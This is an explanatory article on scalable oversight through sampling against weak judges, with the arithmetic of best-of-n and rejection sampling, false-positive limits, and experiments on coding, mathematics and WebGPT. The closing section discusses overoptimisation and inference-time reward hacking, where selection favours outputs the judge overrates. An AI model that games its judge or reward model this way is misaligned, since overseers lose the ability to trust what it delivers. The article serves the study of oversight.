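# Sampling and search against weak judges as a means of oversight

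## Letting a weak judge pick from a strong model's outputs

Sampling against a weak judge is a proposed way of overseeing AI systems that are more capable than their overseers. A strong model writes many answers to the same request, and a person or a weaker model reads them and picks one. The proposal is part of scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as the design of protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. It is simpler to set up than other proposals in that area, such as having models argue against each other or split a hard question into easier ones.

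A weak judge may be able to pick good outputs from a strong model because many things are easier to check than to produce. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large primes multiply to a given number, even when finding the primes is infeasible. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) points out that scalable oversight methods typically rely on some special structure of this kind. But checking is rarely as reliable as multiplication. A judge who can usually tell good answers from bad ones still misjudges some, so searching through more answers for the one the judge likes best might find better answers, or it might mostly find bad ones that the judge overrates.

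### A hundred proofs and a non-specialist

Suppose an officer at a research foundation needs a proof of a lemma that a team of engineers wants to rely on. She last studied mathematics at school. She asks a strong model for 100 proofs and has to pass one on.

The model is the *generator*, the officer is the *judge*, and each proof is a *candidate*. A judge can also be a weaker language model, a suite of software tests, or a reward model trained to predict which outputs people will prefer. The judge accepts, rejects or scores candidates without access to the right answer. If a specialist later referees the proof the officer chose, the specialist's verdict is *ground truth*, and it is used only to measure how good the officer's choice was.

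She can choose in two ways. In *best-of-n*, she collects n candidates, scores them all and submits the highest scorer. In *rejection sampling*, she reads one candidate at a time and submits the first she accepts. Many researchers use the two names interchangeably, including OpenAI in a post on Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target). But the difference matters for oversight. Best-of-n always submits something, even when all 100 proofs are wrong. With rejection sampling, a strict officer may read for a very long time and submit nothing.

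Two more quantities describe the generator. The *solve rate*, p, is the probability that a single candidate is correct. *Coverage* is the probability that at least one of n candidates is correct. If the candidates are independent and all have the same solve rate, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a solve rate of 3%, coverage is 26% for ten proofs and 95% for a hundred, so an officer with a hundred proofs very probably has a correct one. But if she picks at random, her pick is correct 3% of the time, the same as if she had asked for a single proof, so any improvement has to come from her judging.

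Mathematicians face a version of this with AI-written proofs. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Mint reported in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof that a computer can check.

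### Three senses of amplifying oversight

People who say that selection amplifies a judge's oversight can mean at least three things, in rising order of strength:

1. The pick is better than a random sample from the generator.
2. The pick is better than what the judge could have produced alone.
3. The judge can trust the pick enough to act on it.

Suppose the officer repeats her exercise over many lemmas, and the referees find that 12% of her picks are correct. That is four times the solve rate, so she has amplified her oversight in the first sense. She has also amplified it in the second sense, because she could not have proved any of the lemmas herself. But engineers who built on her picks would be relying on a wrong proof about seven times in eight.

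The second sense is easy to satisfy by accident. A randomly chosen proof is correct 3% of the time, which is already better than anything the officer could write. If the generator is strong enough, a judge can satisfy the second sense by picking at random, so such a result is evidence about oversight only if the judge's pick also beats a random sample.

The third sense depends on the stakes and requires the judge to have some idea of her own error rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for a more demanding standard, an oversight signal as good as one from a human who understood all the reasons behind an output and could reflect on it without limit. The officer, by contrast, may well pick a correct proof without knowing why it is correct.

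People often treat evidence that selected answers beat random ones as evidence that a judge can act on the selected answers. One reason is probably that the first claim is easier to test. An experimenter only needs people to compare pairs of answers, or a benchmark with known solutions. Testing the second claim requires the error rate on the tasks for which the judge was needed, and nobody has the ground truth for many of those.

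*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, write patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with hidden tests. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. A selector built from critics and pairwise comparisons, with no access to the hidden tests, picked a correct patch on 76.4%, which is 78.3% of the gain a perfect judge would have made over a single attempt. This is a strong result in the first sense, but a maintainer who merged every pick would still merge a broken patch on nearly a quarter of the tasks. On 21% of the tasks none of the eight patches was correct, and on only 2.6% did the selector miss a correct one. The maintainer has no way to tell which tasks these are. A judge good enough for the third sense therefore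 has to notice when the whole batch is bad, and a gain over random sampling does not measure that ability.

### The argument in four premises

The case for acting on a weak judge's picks runs roughly as follows.

1. A good candidate is among the samples.
2. The judge can recognise it.
3. That ability survives selection for high scores.
4. The mistakes that remain are affordable.

If all four premises hold, the judge can act on the pick. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the judge selects it if one exists. Premise 1 concerns the first factor, and premises 2 and 3 concern the second. Premise 4 is outside the formula because it depends on how bad a failure would be.

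Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that Premises 1 and 2 are logically separate. In their construction, a task has M possible answers, all of them right except one, and the generator draws uniformly from all M, whichever answer is wrong. If M is 1,000, a sample is right 99.9% of the time. But the samples look the same whichever answer is wrong, so a judge who sees only the samples can't tell which answer to avoid, even after a million draws. That information has to come from somewhere else, such as running the code, checking the proof, or knowing the subject. The researchers also saw a practical counterpart on SWE-bench. When they gave the selector more context from the code repository but kept the pool of candidate patches (from a different model, Qwen3.6-27B) fixed, the share of the available gain that it recovered rose from 24% to 40%.

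For the officer, premise 2 means that she does better than chance when given one correct and one incorrect proof. This is plausible because many wrong proofs contain gaps that a careful layperson can see, such as an undefined symbol or a case that the author announces but never treats. It is disputed whether the premise remains plausible when the generator is far more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites scaling-law experiments in which every oversight protocol tested succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

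People tend to leave out premise 3. An officer who is right about most pairs can still be wrong about the pair that decides her final choice. Suppose 90 of the 100 proofs have visible gaps and she correctly discards them. The other ten all read well, and her layperson's checks can't find faults in any of them. Her accuracy over all 100 proofs is therefore a poor guide to her accuracy on those ten. This leads to two kinds of failure. If she only accepts or rejects proofs, and accepts some fraction of the wrong ones, her success rate has a ceiling that more samples can't raise. If she ranks the proofs and takes the one with the highest score, then with enough *selection pressure* (the strength with which the choice favours high scores) the true quality of her picks may fall while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

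Premise 4 is much harder to satisfy on some tasks than on others. A wrong mathematics manuscript wastes some of its readers' time, and someone can find a sign error within a day. If the officer were choosing among 100 research plans instead, a subtly bad one might use up a year and a budget before anyone noticed, and perhaps nobody would ever learn that plan 37 was better. A judge with the same error rate on both tasks can therefore satisfy premise 4 for manuscripts but fail it for research plans.

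### Coverage climbs and selection stalls

The best-known support for premise 1 is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The paper drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from then mid-sized open models on school mathematics, competition programming and formal proofs, and up to 250 per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues. Coverage rose on all of them. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and produced at least one passing patch for 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On MATH, a set of competition-style word problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems in one try but covered 57% of them in 10,000.

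Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve often fits the growth of coverage c with the number of samples k:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Both are negative when coverage climbs towards 100%. Putting the two Llama figures for MATH into the formula gives b ≈ −0.54, which means that each tenfold increase in samples shrinks the uncovered share of problems to about 30% of what it was. That is steady progress, but much slower than the officer's formula predicts. The reason is that problems are not equally hard. Iyengar works this out for the same model on the same 128 MATH problems. Its average solve rate is 27%, which would give 96% coverage at ten tries if every problem had that rate. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. A second model does not help as much as one might hope, since it tends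 to get stuck on the same ones: the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, problem by problem, correlate at 0.80.

A judge cannot pick a correct answer if the generator never produces one. The Pythia models solved none of the competition programming problems, even with 10,000 samples each. Brown and colleagues attribute this to how little code the models saw in training.

Premise 1 still holds in a qualified form. For tasks that the generator can solve occasionally, enough samples will usually contain a solution. However, the mathematics results are graded only on the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a success, and some of Pythia's 57% is presumably guesswork. Brown and colleagues checked for this in a stronger model by reading 105 chains of reasoning that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct answers on easier problems. The reasoning was valid in over 90% of them. A lucky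 guess wouldn't help the officer anyway, because a proof consists entirely of reasoning and has no final answer to guess.

The judges did much less well in the same experiments. For the two sets of word problems, which had no automatic check, Brown and colleagues tried three common ways of selecting an answer: a majority vote over final answers, the top score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward-model scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. On MATH, coverage rose by more than 15 points between 100 and 10,000 samples, but the accuracy of the method that improved the most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar reanalysed the released samples and found that a majority vote stayed near 43% with coverage at 98%.

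Majority voting fails when correct answers are rare. A correct answer that appears in 1% of samples loses to a wrong answer that appears in 20%, and drawing more samples only makes the loss more certain. Extra samples raise coverage by adding these rare correct answers, so the vote cannot make use of them. The reward model scores each solution separately, so in principle it could pick out a single good one among thousands, and the valid reasoning that Brown and colleagues found suggests that there were good solutions to pick. The reward model was respectable for its time, with eight billion parameters and a high rank on a public leaderboard for judging reasoning, but it still could not find the rare correct solutions.

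These models are old, so the 41% figure doesn't establish a limit on what selection can do today. In the SWE-bench result of Sunkaraneni and colleagues, selection fell less than three points short of coverage, compared with more than fifty in the MATH experiment. But they chose among eight candidates from a generator that was right two times in three. The proposal matters most for tasks where the generator is seldom right, because those tasks call for hundreds of samples, and the 2024 experiments are closer to that case.

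### Selecting instead of training

Somebody with a weak judge could also use its verdicts to train the generator. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much research on scalable oversight aims to produce training signals, whereas at deployment the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept an answer. Selection operates at deployment, and it appeals for three reasons to people who worry about oversight.

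To begin with, it leaves the generator's weights alone. A model trained on a weak judge's verdicts may learn to reproduce the judge's errors, a possibility that Burns and colleagues raise at the outset of their work on training strong models with weak labels. Their results were better than that. GPT-4 trained naively on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks, though the method did poorly at training reward models. So training can offer something that selection cannot, a generator that has improved for good. What selection offers in exchange is that its mistakes are reversible. If the officer finds out that she has been falling for proofs with impressive notation, she can go back to the same 100 candidates and choose again. The generator has learned nothing from her weakness. (It may have learned something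 from earlier judges. Most deployed models have been through training on human approval, and choosing a small n does not undo it.)

The operator also chooses n, which limits the probability of submitting a disastrous output. Suppose a fraction q of the generator's outputs are disastrous in a way that the judge misses or even scores highly. Best-of-n can submit a disaster only if at least one of the n candidates is disastrous, which has probability at most n·q. With 100 samples, a one-in-a-million flaw has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of reaching the user on each request, however bad the judge is. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly updates the model towards higher scores, has no such simple limit.

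Finally, the operator can calculate the selection pressure. OpenAI's post measures it by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here from the generator's own outputs to the submitted ones. For best-of-n with no tied scores, the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

in units called nats. Sixteen samples come to 1.8 nats, a hundred to 3.6, and it takes about 60,000 to reach 10. For rejection sampling the pressure depends on how strict the judge is: it equals −log s, where s is the share of candidates that the judge accepts. An officer who accepts one proof in twenty applies 3.0 nats, about as much as best-of-53.

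An experimenter who has ground truth for one batch of candidates can work out how best-of-n would have done at every smaller n, without drawing new samples. She first ranks the N candidates by the judge's score, from worst to best. The candidate at rank i is the winner in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets of size n, where C(a, b) counts the ways of choosing b things from a. Weighting each candidate's true quality by that fraction and summing gives the expected quality of the pick. In a batch of 100 proofs with n = 10, the officer's favourite has a weight of 10% and her second choice 9.1%. The foundation can use this method only on a lemma whose proofs specialists can referee. If they referee one such batch for an old lemma, the foundation can see how the quality of the officer's picks would have changed as n rose from 1 to 100, and where it would have stopped rising.

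The operator has this control partly because best-of-n is a weak optimiser. Optimisation pressure grows only with the logarithm of n, while the compute required grows in proportion to n and must be spent again on every request. OpenAI's post accordingly treats best-of-n as a tool for small amounts of optimisation and turns to reinforcement learning for more. This limit may be useful to an overseer who doubts the judge, since optimising heavily against it would take a lot of compute.

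### WebGPT's best-of-64

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early success from OpenAI. It taught versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through text commands, quoting passages and writing an answer with references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The models first learned from about 6,000 human demonstrations. People then compared pairs of the models' answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. The largest system, with 175 billion parameters, wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model ranked highest.

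People preferred the selected answer to an answer from the same model without selection 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection may have done better because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts, and the reward model could compare the findings in hindsight. People also preferred the selected answers to those of human demonstrators using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

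The 68% is good evidence for amplification in the first sense, at a pressure of about 3.2 nats. The 56% is partial evidence for the second, since the demonstrators were people using the same tools for the same task, though they were not the judge. The experiment is less informative about *weak* judges, because the reward model was the same size as the generator. It also used people's preferences both to train the judge and to grade its picks. If the labellers shared a bias towards confident prose or long lists of references, the reward model would have learned it and the evaluation would have counted it as quality.

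Nakano and colleagues ran one test closer to ground truth, on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions written to trip up people who hold common misconceptions. Evaluators scored the answers on truth rather than preference. The best-of-64 system gave true answers 75% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. These results were better than plain GPT-3's and worse than people's.

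## How false positives limit a judge that accepts or rejects

WebGPT's reward model could rank 64 answers from best to worst, but many judges can only accept or reject an answer. A test suite passes a program or fails it, and a layperson who has read a proof may only be able to say whether it looks right. We can work out how many mistakes are too many for such a judge with simple arithmetic.

The judge accepts a correct candidate with probability t, its *true-positive rate*, and a wrong candidate with probability f, its *false-positive rate*. If the generator's solve rate is p, then a fraction pt of all candidates are correct ones that the judge accepts, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong ones that it accepts. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct:

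precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This is easier to reason about as odds. Dividing the correct acceptances by the wrong ones gives

odds that an accepted candidate is correct = p/(1 − p) × t/f.

Before the judge looks at a candidate, the odds that it is correct are p/(1 − p). An acceptance multiplies them by t/f.

Suppose the foundation officer accepts 88% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. She is right about four proofs in five, and most people would call her a fairly good judge. Her acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 4.4. But with a solve rate of 3%, those odds start at 1 to 32 and rise only to about 1 to 7, which is the 12% success rate in the earlier example.

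Language models can be worse than that at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Iyengar analysed eight models' verdicts on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.8.

### More samples, same precision

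Now let the officer read up to n proofs and submit the first one she accepts. She accepts any given proof with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, so she accepts at least one of n with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Whichever proof she accepts is correct with probability pt/s. Iyengar proves that her chance of submitting a correct proof is exactly the product:

success = (pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The formula also holds if she reads all n proofs and picks at random among those she accepts. If the proofs arrive in a random order, the first one she accepts is already a random pick from all those she would accept, so reading the rest doesn't help her.

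The number of samples, n, affects only the second factor, the chance that the officer accepts something. It doesn't affect the first factor, precision, because each proof is a fresh draw from the same generator and she applies the same standard to all of them. A proof she accepts after rejecting 40 others is no more likely to be correct than one she accepts on the first try.

With one proof, the officer submits a correct one 2.6% of the time. This is slightly worse than not judging, because she sometimes rejects a correct proof and has no other to submit. The rate rises to 11.0% with ten proofs and 12.0% with a hundred, while coverage rises from 3% with one proof to 95% with a hundred. Over the same range, her chance of submitting a wrong proof rises from 19% to 88%, because extra samples give her more chances to accept something and most of what she accepts is wrong.

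If a judge has no false positives, however, its precision is 100% whatever the solve rate, and resampling only takes more time. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that agents that retry each step until a perfect checker accepts it finish with zero error, and that the average number of attempts per step is one divided by the solve rate. For the officer's lemma, that would be about 33 proofs. Software that checks formal proofs comes close to this ideal, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the lemma the engineers need. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) notes that proof checkers in general establish a result only relative to its formal statement and to a trusted implementation.

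An imperfect judge can also behave almost like a perfect one if n is small enough. Iyengar shows that false positives lower the success rate by at most n × f. A judge who accepts one wrong answer in 10,000 loses at most one percentage point over a hundred samples. For the officer, whose f is 20%, the bound reaches 100 percentage points at the fifth proof and is no longer useful.

All of this assumes the candidates for a task are independent. If the generator keeps writing the same flawed proof in slightly different words, an officer who would accept one copy would probably accept them all, and her hundred proofs are equivalent to far fewer than a hundred independent draws. Iyengar lists near-duplicates among the things his formula leaves out.

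### How good the judge must be on hard tasks

Rearranging the odds formula gives the highest false-positive rate that is compatible with a target precision P:

f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P.

If the solve rate is 1%, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers, and the target is 99%, the formula gives f ≈ 0.00009. The judge can therefore accept at most about one in 11,000 wrong answers. The table gives this limit for other solve rates, keeping t = 0.9.

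| Solve rate | For 90% precision, accept at most | For 99% precision, accept at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 wrong answer in 10 | 1 in 110 |
| 10% | 1 in 90 | 1 in 990 |
| 1% | 1 in 990 | 1 in 10,890 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,990 | 1 in 109,890 |

When the solve rate falls tenfold, the judge's false positive rate must also fall about tenfold to keep accepted answers equally reliable. The requirement is therefore strictest when the generator is seldom right, which is when sampling and search matter most.

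*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* works through a similar case, with a solve rate of 1%, t = 0.9 and f = 0.01. The checker accepts only one in a hundred wrong answers, but its precision is 47.6%, so slightly more than half of the answers it accepts are wrong.

A target of 99% is reasonable when people build on several accepted proofs, because errors add up. If the engineers rely on ten lemmas and each accepted proof is independently correct with probability 99%, all ten hold with probability about 90%. If precision is only 90%, that probability falls to about 35%.

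The officer could try to lower f by rejecting any proof she doubts at all. She would then reject more correct proofs too, but precision depends only on the ratio t/f. If strictness halves t and divides f by ten, precision improves. She can make up for the lost correct proofs by reading more, but only if she has more to read. In Iyengar's analysis of a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a language model judged the patches. With a single patch per issue, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best plan was to ignore the judge with one patch, use a lenient threshold with two, and make it stricter from four upwards.

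She could also spend longer on each proof. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, models the false-positive rate as falling in proportion to w^(−a), where w is checking effort, and concludes that a judge should work harder on each candidate as valid ones become rarer. If a = 1, a tenfold drop in the solve rate requires about ten times the effort per candidate. The judge must also check about ten times as many candidates before finding a correct one, so the total effort grows about a hundredfold. The model also assumes that more effort always uncovers more errors, which seems doubtful for a weak judge, since an officer who has never heard of uniform convergence won't find the step that needs it by rereading the proof.

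### Three ways for selection to defeat itself

Low precision is not always a failure, since it may still beat the available alternatives. Let B be the benefit of a right pick and C the cost of a wrong one, and let submitting nothing be worth zero. Selection defeats itself if any of these conditions holds:

1. The false-positive rate exceeds the true-positive rate, so the pick is worse than a random sample.
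2. Precision is below C/(B + C), so the pick is worse than nothing.
3. The pick is worse than a cheaper alternative, such as the judge's own answer.

When f exceeds t, the ratio t/f is below one and an acceptance is evidence *against* the candidate. This could happen to the officer if correct proofs tend to use unfamiliar machinery while wrong ones gloss over the difficulties and read smoothly. Suppose half the proofs are correct, and she accepts 60% of those but 80% of the wrong ones. Then only 43% of the proofs she accepts are correct. A foundation that knew this could do better by submitting the proofs she rejects, 67% of which would be correct, but it probably would not know.

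At precision P, the average value of a pick is P × B − (1 − P) × C, which is positive only if P exceeds the threshold C/(B + C). If a wrong pick does as much harm as a right one does good, the judge needs more than 50% precision. If it does four times as much harm, she needs more than 80%. The officer's 12% would be enough only if the benefit of a correct proof were more than seven times the harm of a wrong one. That could be true of speculative ideas that engineers can test in an afternoon, but it is very unlikely for a lemma used in a bridge design.

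Comparing the judge's picks with simpler alternatives matters most on tasks of medium difficulty. A judge who can solve 40% of a set of tasks on her own has no use for picks that are right 30% of the time, even if they are right three times as often as random samples. The officer has no answer of her own, but her foundation might have a better generator whose first attempt beats her pick from a hundred samples.

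### When some tasks are harder than others

Suppose every task has the same solve rate. If an accepted candidate has positive value on average, the operator should sample until the judge accepts one, and if it has negative value, she shouldn't sample at all. An intermediate n can be best only when tasks differ in solve rate and nobody can tell in advance which are hard.

Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 50%, and half are hard, with a solve rate of 1%. On both, the judge accepts correct answers at a rate of t = 0.9 and wrong answers at a rate of f = 0.1. Accepting a correct answer scores 1, accepting a wrong one scores −1, and abstaining scores 0. On an easy task, an accepted answer is correct 90% of the time, so its average score is 0.8. On a hard task, it is correct 8.3% of the time, so its average score is −0.83.

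With one sample per task, the judge accepts the sample on half of the easy tasks but only 11% of the hard ones. The easy tasks dominate, and the average value is 0.155 per task. In each later round, the judge accepts a sample on half of the easy tasks still open but only a tenth of the hard ones, so hard tasks make up a growing share of those left.

| Sample | Share of answers first accepted at this sample that are correct | Average value per task when stopping here |
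|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.155 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.215 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.229 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.222 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.206 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.116 |
| no limit | – | −0.017 |

The value peaks at three samples. A wrong pick loses as much value as a right one gains, so the threshold C/(B + C) is 50%, and the fourth sample is the first whose accepted answers are correct less than half the time. If the operator keeps sampling past 28, the average value drops below zero, and she would have done better not to use the generator at all.

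The judge's precision on any single task stays the same as sampling continues, but the acceptances come from a different mix of tasks. The share of tasks with an accepted answer rises with every sample, from 30% at the first towards 100%, and an operator who watches only that share may well take the rise for progress.

### Resampling programs until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on real programs. Their judge was the few unit tests that come with each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. For ground truth they used HumanEval+, which has the same problems but many more tests. They left out 14 problems on which the original tests failed programs that passed the extended ones, so the judge's only errors were false positives.

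The false positives were programs with ordinary bugs. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a generated program also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The researchers drew 200 programs per problem from each model. For every limit K up to 200, they submitted the first program that passed among the first K, if any did. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Submitting nothing scored 0, and there was no penalty for drawing more samples. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the samples.

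In many of these settings the best K was below 10. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best K was at most five for all four models shown, which were from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best K was zero.

Stroebl and colleagues explain this by the same sorting of tasks as in the example above. On HumanEval, a model solves most problems either nearly always or hardly ever. For Llama 3.1 8B, they describe 58% of the problems as easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% as hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests reject 75% of wrong programs. With these numbers, one rejection raises the probability that a problem is hard from 42% to 83%. The best number of attempts is then two if the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit from a correct one, one if the harm is twice the benefit, and zero if it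 is ten times the benefit.

If a cheaper, weaker model's programs are correct less often, even after passing the tests, than a strong model's first attempts, the weaker model can never match the strong model's accuracy, however many samples it draws. In the experiment, this was true of several of the weaker models compared with a single attempt by GPT-4o.

In oversight the generator is stronger than the judge, but the generators in this experiment were weak by today's standards, and the judge was a set of tests that people had written. The same arithmetic applies to oversight, but the best K depends on the generator and the judge. It varied a good deal even within the experiment. As K grew, the share of wrong programs among those submitted rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, for which more attempts were worthwhile. The researchers found no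 explanation for the difference. They also chose the costs themselves, and give no evidence of how much harm a wrong program does in any real deployment.

### Late acceptances in newer experiments

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. They were choosing solutions to train a model on, and sorted problems by how many attempts the model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution. Human experts then checked a sample of the accepted solutions and judged 28% wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for those that needed three or four, and 49% for those that needed five to eight.

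Rao and colleagues also prove that the share of wrong solutions must rise in this way if the checker accepts every correct solution, f is the same on every problem, and all solve rates are equally likely before sampling. The later the first acceptance comes, the more plausible a low solve rate becomes. Precision is lower when the solve rate is lower, so a late acceptance is more likely to be wrong than an early one.

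Two language models that reread the solutions found far fewer errors than the experts did. For the problems that took five to eight attempts, one model judged 24% of the accepted solutions wrong and the other 13%. This difference affects the choice of n for an operator who sets it by the threshold C/(B + C). If a wrong solution does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, at least 67% of accepted solutions must be correct. By the experts' count, only solutions accepted within two attempts meet that threshold, but by either model's count all of them do. An operator who relied on a model for the audit would therefore keep sampling long after she should have stopped.

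Iyengar's analysis qualifies the advice to take few samples, because it shows that how fast success levels off depends on how false positives are spread over tasks. If f is above some minimum on every task, success approaches its ceiling exponentially fast. If f is close to zero on many tasks, extra samples can keep raising success for much longer. The second case includes CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems whose public tests accept no wrong programs on most problems and many on a few. As the budget per problem grew from the equivalent of 4 samples from an eight-billion-parameter model to the equivalent of 256, the share of problems with a correct submission rose from 2.9% to 15.3% without levelling off.

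So we should expect a best n below 10 when hard problems are common and the tests miss many errors on them, but not in general. Iyengar, however, scores a wrong submission the same as no submission. This amounts to setting C to zero, and extra samples can't hurt when wrong picks carry no penalty. The CodeContests result therefore shows that large n can be useful when the judge has few false positives, but not where the best n would lie if wrong programs did damage.

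The uneven spread of false positives is also a reason to distrust an average. Measuring f over a fixed set of tasks gives a single figure, but sampling until acceptance concentrates the submissions from hard tasks wherever f is high. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves a limit on the total number of wrong acceptances over a long series of decisions, but the proof needs a bound on the error of each decision given everything that came before, which a good average on a static test set does not provide.

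Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, built artificial judges that reject 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs and applied them to solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to recent competition problems. Drawing more samples helped mainly when the judge was strong. The odds formula may explain this. Even if the best of these judges accepts every correct program, it only multiplies the odds that a program is correct by four, so if 10% of the samples are correct, 31% of the accepted ones are.

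The same researchers tested an alternative that needs no judge for the target problem. The model invents related practice problems, checks its answers to them by running code, and trains on the results before attempting the real problem. Across the whole problem set, this training beat selection at every judge strength tested. But it gained almost nothing on problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, where plain sampling with a strong judge did slightly better. On very hard problems, an overseer with a weak judge gets little from either method.

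### Declining to answer

Rejection sampling with a limit on n lets the judge abstain when no candidate is good enough. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an operator who gives up after three rejections abstains on 42% of the tasks, and 85% of those are hard, so the limit works as a crude detector of difficulty. An operator who knew which tasks were hard could do better by abstaining on all of them and sampling freely on the rest, for an average value of 0.4 instead of 0.229.

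But a judge who is willing to abstain may still rarely do so. Suppose none of the officer's proofs is correct. If she accepts each with probability 20%, then with 20 proofs she finds at least one acceptable 99% of the time. Abstention protects her foundation only if n × f is small, which requires either a very low false-positive rate or very few samples. With few samples, she will seldom see a correct proof of a hard lemma.

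Abstaining may also cause a loss. If the engineers must act by Friday and would lose A by doing nothing, the threshold for submitting a pick falls from C/(B + C) to (C − A)/(B + C), and submitting a doubtful proof may be their best option.

A weak judge can pass doubtful cases to a better one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives the policy that minimizes expected loss when a weak judge is backed by a strong, expensive check. Let w be the probability that an answer is correct, given the weak judge's score. If a strong check counts as a loss of 1, a wrong acceptance as a, and a wrong rejection as b, then the expected loss is a(1 − w) for accepting the answer and bw for rejecting it. Provided that 1/b is less than 1 − 1/a, the best policy is to reject when w is below 1/b, accept when w is above 1 − 1/a, and call the strong check in between.

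If passing on a wrong proof costs the foundation as much as 20 specialist reviews, and discarding a correct one costs as much as 50, the foundation should discard proofs with less than a 2% chance of being correct and accept without review only those with more than a 95% chance. A proof that the officer accepts has a 12% chance of being correct, so it goes to the specialist. One that she rejects has a 0.5% chance, so the foundation can discard it. The specialist then reads an average of about eight proofs for each correct one, compared with 33 if the officer had not sorted them first.

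That is a real saving, and it requires only that t/f be comfortably above one. Acting on the officer's picks alone requires meeting the far stricter condition in the table of false-positive rates. But the saving also depends on having a specialist who can tell whether the proof is right, and there may be no such person for the tasks that motivate scalable oversight.

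## What happens when the highest score wins

A judge that scores candidates, as WebGPT's reward model did, can pass over ninety-nine acceptable candidates for one that looks outstanding, while a judge that only accepts or rejects can't rank the ones it accepts. But the top candidate may look outstanding because the judge has misjudged it, and a larger pool contains more misjudged candidates as well as more good ones. Goodhart's law predicts that picking the top score will cause problems, but not whether it will only waste some of the judge's effort or make its picks worse than random ones. That depends on how the judge's errors are distributed, and above all on the largest errors.

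### True value plus error

Suppose the foundation officer has to fund one research plan out of many. Each plan has a true value that nobody can observe, and

score = true value + error.

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and her errors follow an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. She is then a poor judge, preferring the better of two random plans about 65% of the time.

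Her scores have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and true value contributes one fifth of it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that in this normal case a candidate's expected true value is its score multiplied by that fraction. Her highest score among 16, 100 and 1,000 plans averages 3.95, 5.61 and 7.25, so the expected true value of her pick is 0.79, 1.12 and 1.45, and error makes up the other 80% of the winning score on average in each case.

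An officer who took the 7.25 at face value would be badly disappointed. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. If the officer knows how large her errors tend to be, she can correct for this by dividing every score by five.

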